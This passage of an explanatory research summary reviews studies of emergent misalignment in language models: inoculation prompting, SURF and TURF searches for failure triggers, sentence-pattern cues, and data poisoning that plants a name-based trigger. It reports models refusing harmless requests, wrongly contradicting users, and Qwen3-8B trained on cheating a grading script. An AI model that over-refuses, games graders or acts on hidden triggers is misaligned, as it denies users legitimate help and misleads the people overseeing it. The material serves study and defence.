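DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the exact prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when it trained on another model's answers and reasoning, and to 6.3% when it trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The reasoning text therefore accounts for little of the improvement. It may help by giving a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, for instance that the user asked for one.

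Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude, with on-policy reinforcement learning and written reasoning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Those tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so the prompt could still trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments used small supervised training runs, which may overstate the problem.

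### Chunky post-training

Innocuous training data can also lead a model to use a behaviour in the wrong context. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many data sets, which teach behaviours such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also pick up accidental features of each set, such as its phrasing, and use them as cues for the behaviour that set teaches.

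When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer, so the error was evidently not in its arithmetic. It also wrongly answered no all 20 times when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" These two questions are nearly identical in wording and meaning, so a person could not use either similarity to predict which prompts trigger the error.

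Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to search for such failures. It starts from a description of the failure and a large list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian", and repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from the list.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
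4. SURF keeps the worst cases and picks their features more often in the next round.

The table gives the share of 75 prompts from the end of the search that produced a failure:

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring needs such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
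| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

These figures measure how well a search found failures, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. One search of 20 rounds tries about 7,200 prompts and keeps the worst, so 100% means only that SURF found enough harmless requests that the model refused. A low figure could mean that the model is robust or that the search went badly. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and sampled many answers, though, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of cases. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude greatly reduced the rates.

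### Tracing a failure to its data

A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, whose training data is public. TURF first describes what is wrong with an answer, such as that it contains code nobody requested. It then finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts how often each feature appears in the prompts for those answers. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count.

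Formal vocabulary was the suspected trigger for unrequested code, and it accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those cases come from a single set of coding problems.

Such counts only suggest a cause, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a question's false assumption, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections or adding questions with true assumptions reduced these false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the data set that taught the model to push back also reduced false denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

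Murray and colleagues then put earlier exchanges in the prompt before the question about an invention. Every kind of exchange made false denials less common, even those in which the assistant rejected a claim. If the model mainly copied from its context, examples of rejection should have made denials more common. Murray and colleagues suggest that the training examples had no earlier exchanges, so any context made the prompt less like them. Here, resemblance to the training data seems to have mattered more than resemblance to the examples in the prompt.

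### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar can act as a cue in the same way. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes how researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact, such as the country a place is in. They then asked for the same facts in a pattern that belonged to another subject:

| Model size | Accuracy with the usual pattern | With another subject's pattern |
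|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern hardly changed accuracy, which was between 90% and 93%. The models therefore relied on the pattern even when the sentence no longer expressed the relationship.

The evidence from models the researchers did not train this way is weaker. On a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with others, but the researchers could not confirm that it had trained on this data. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it. Rewording prompts that a model got right will usually give better results than rewording prompts it got wrong, so a gap could appear even if no pattern was tied to a subject.

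### Where should the boundary fall?

Some of these findings, such as Franklin's lightning rod and the privacy questions, can be explained as useful behaviour appearing in the wrong context. An assistant should write code for programmers, correct false assumptions and tell scientists to keep their data, so the only fault in these cases is where the boundary between contexts falls. Murray and colleagues take a similar position, describing the behaviours they found as often desirable in the right place. But this explanation doesn't cover poisonous recipes, which are wrong in every context, or harmful answers about a fishing trip, which go beyond anything in the training data.

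Where the reply does apply, the boundary can be moved by adding examples from its other side. Bakman and colleagues added 50 good answers to privacy questions to their 1,000 training examples, and misalignment fell to about its original level, while thousands of general safety examples did not reliably help. Putting good answers to privacy questions in the prompt also nearly eliminated the problem, so the context can override what the model learned in training. Both fixes require the developer to know which contexts are at risk.

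In the roleplay example, suppose the layer should produce 1 under the inoculation prompt (3, 1). The smallest weights that do this are 0.3 and 0.1, but they also produce 0.8 under the opposite prompt (3, −1). If training also includes clean examples under the opposite prompt, with a target of 0, the weights become 1/6 and 1/2. The behaviour then depends on what the instruction requests, not just on whether it is about roleplay.

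Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, apply this idea to language models. They train on clean examples under varied prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and add the inoculation prompt to the rest of the training data. In all six test cases, this method produced less of the unwanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation when prompts did not request it, even with types of prompt absent from training. The behaviour still appeared when a prompt explicitly requested it.

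Clean examples can also strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

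A kernel smoother with a fixed distance could not behave this way, because clean examples would only reduce the share of weight on the others. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression in which the strength of the behaviour under the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c come from a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. With only poisoned examples, the regression attributes the behaviour mostly to the task of writing lists, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task is not responsible, so the regression attributes the behaviour to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, adding 100,000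 closely matching clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 3% to 76%.

The same thing happened with an inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading script, all with a prompt that encouraged the cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary prompt, so a developer who tested training on the cheating examples alone would have seen little sign of the problem.
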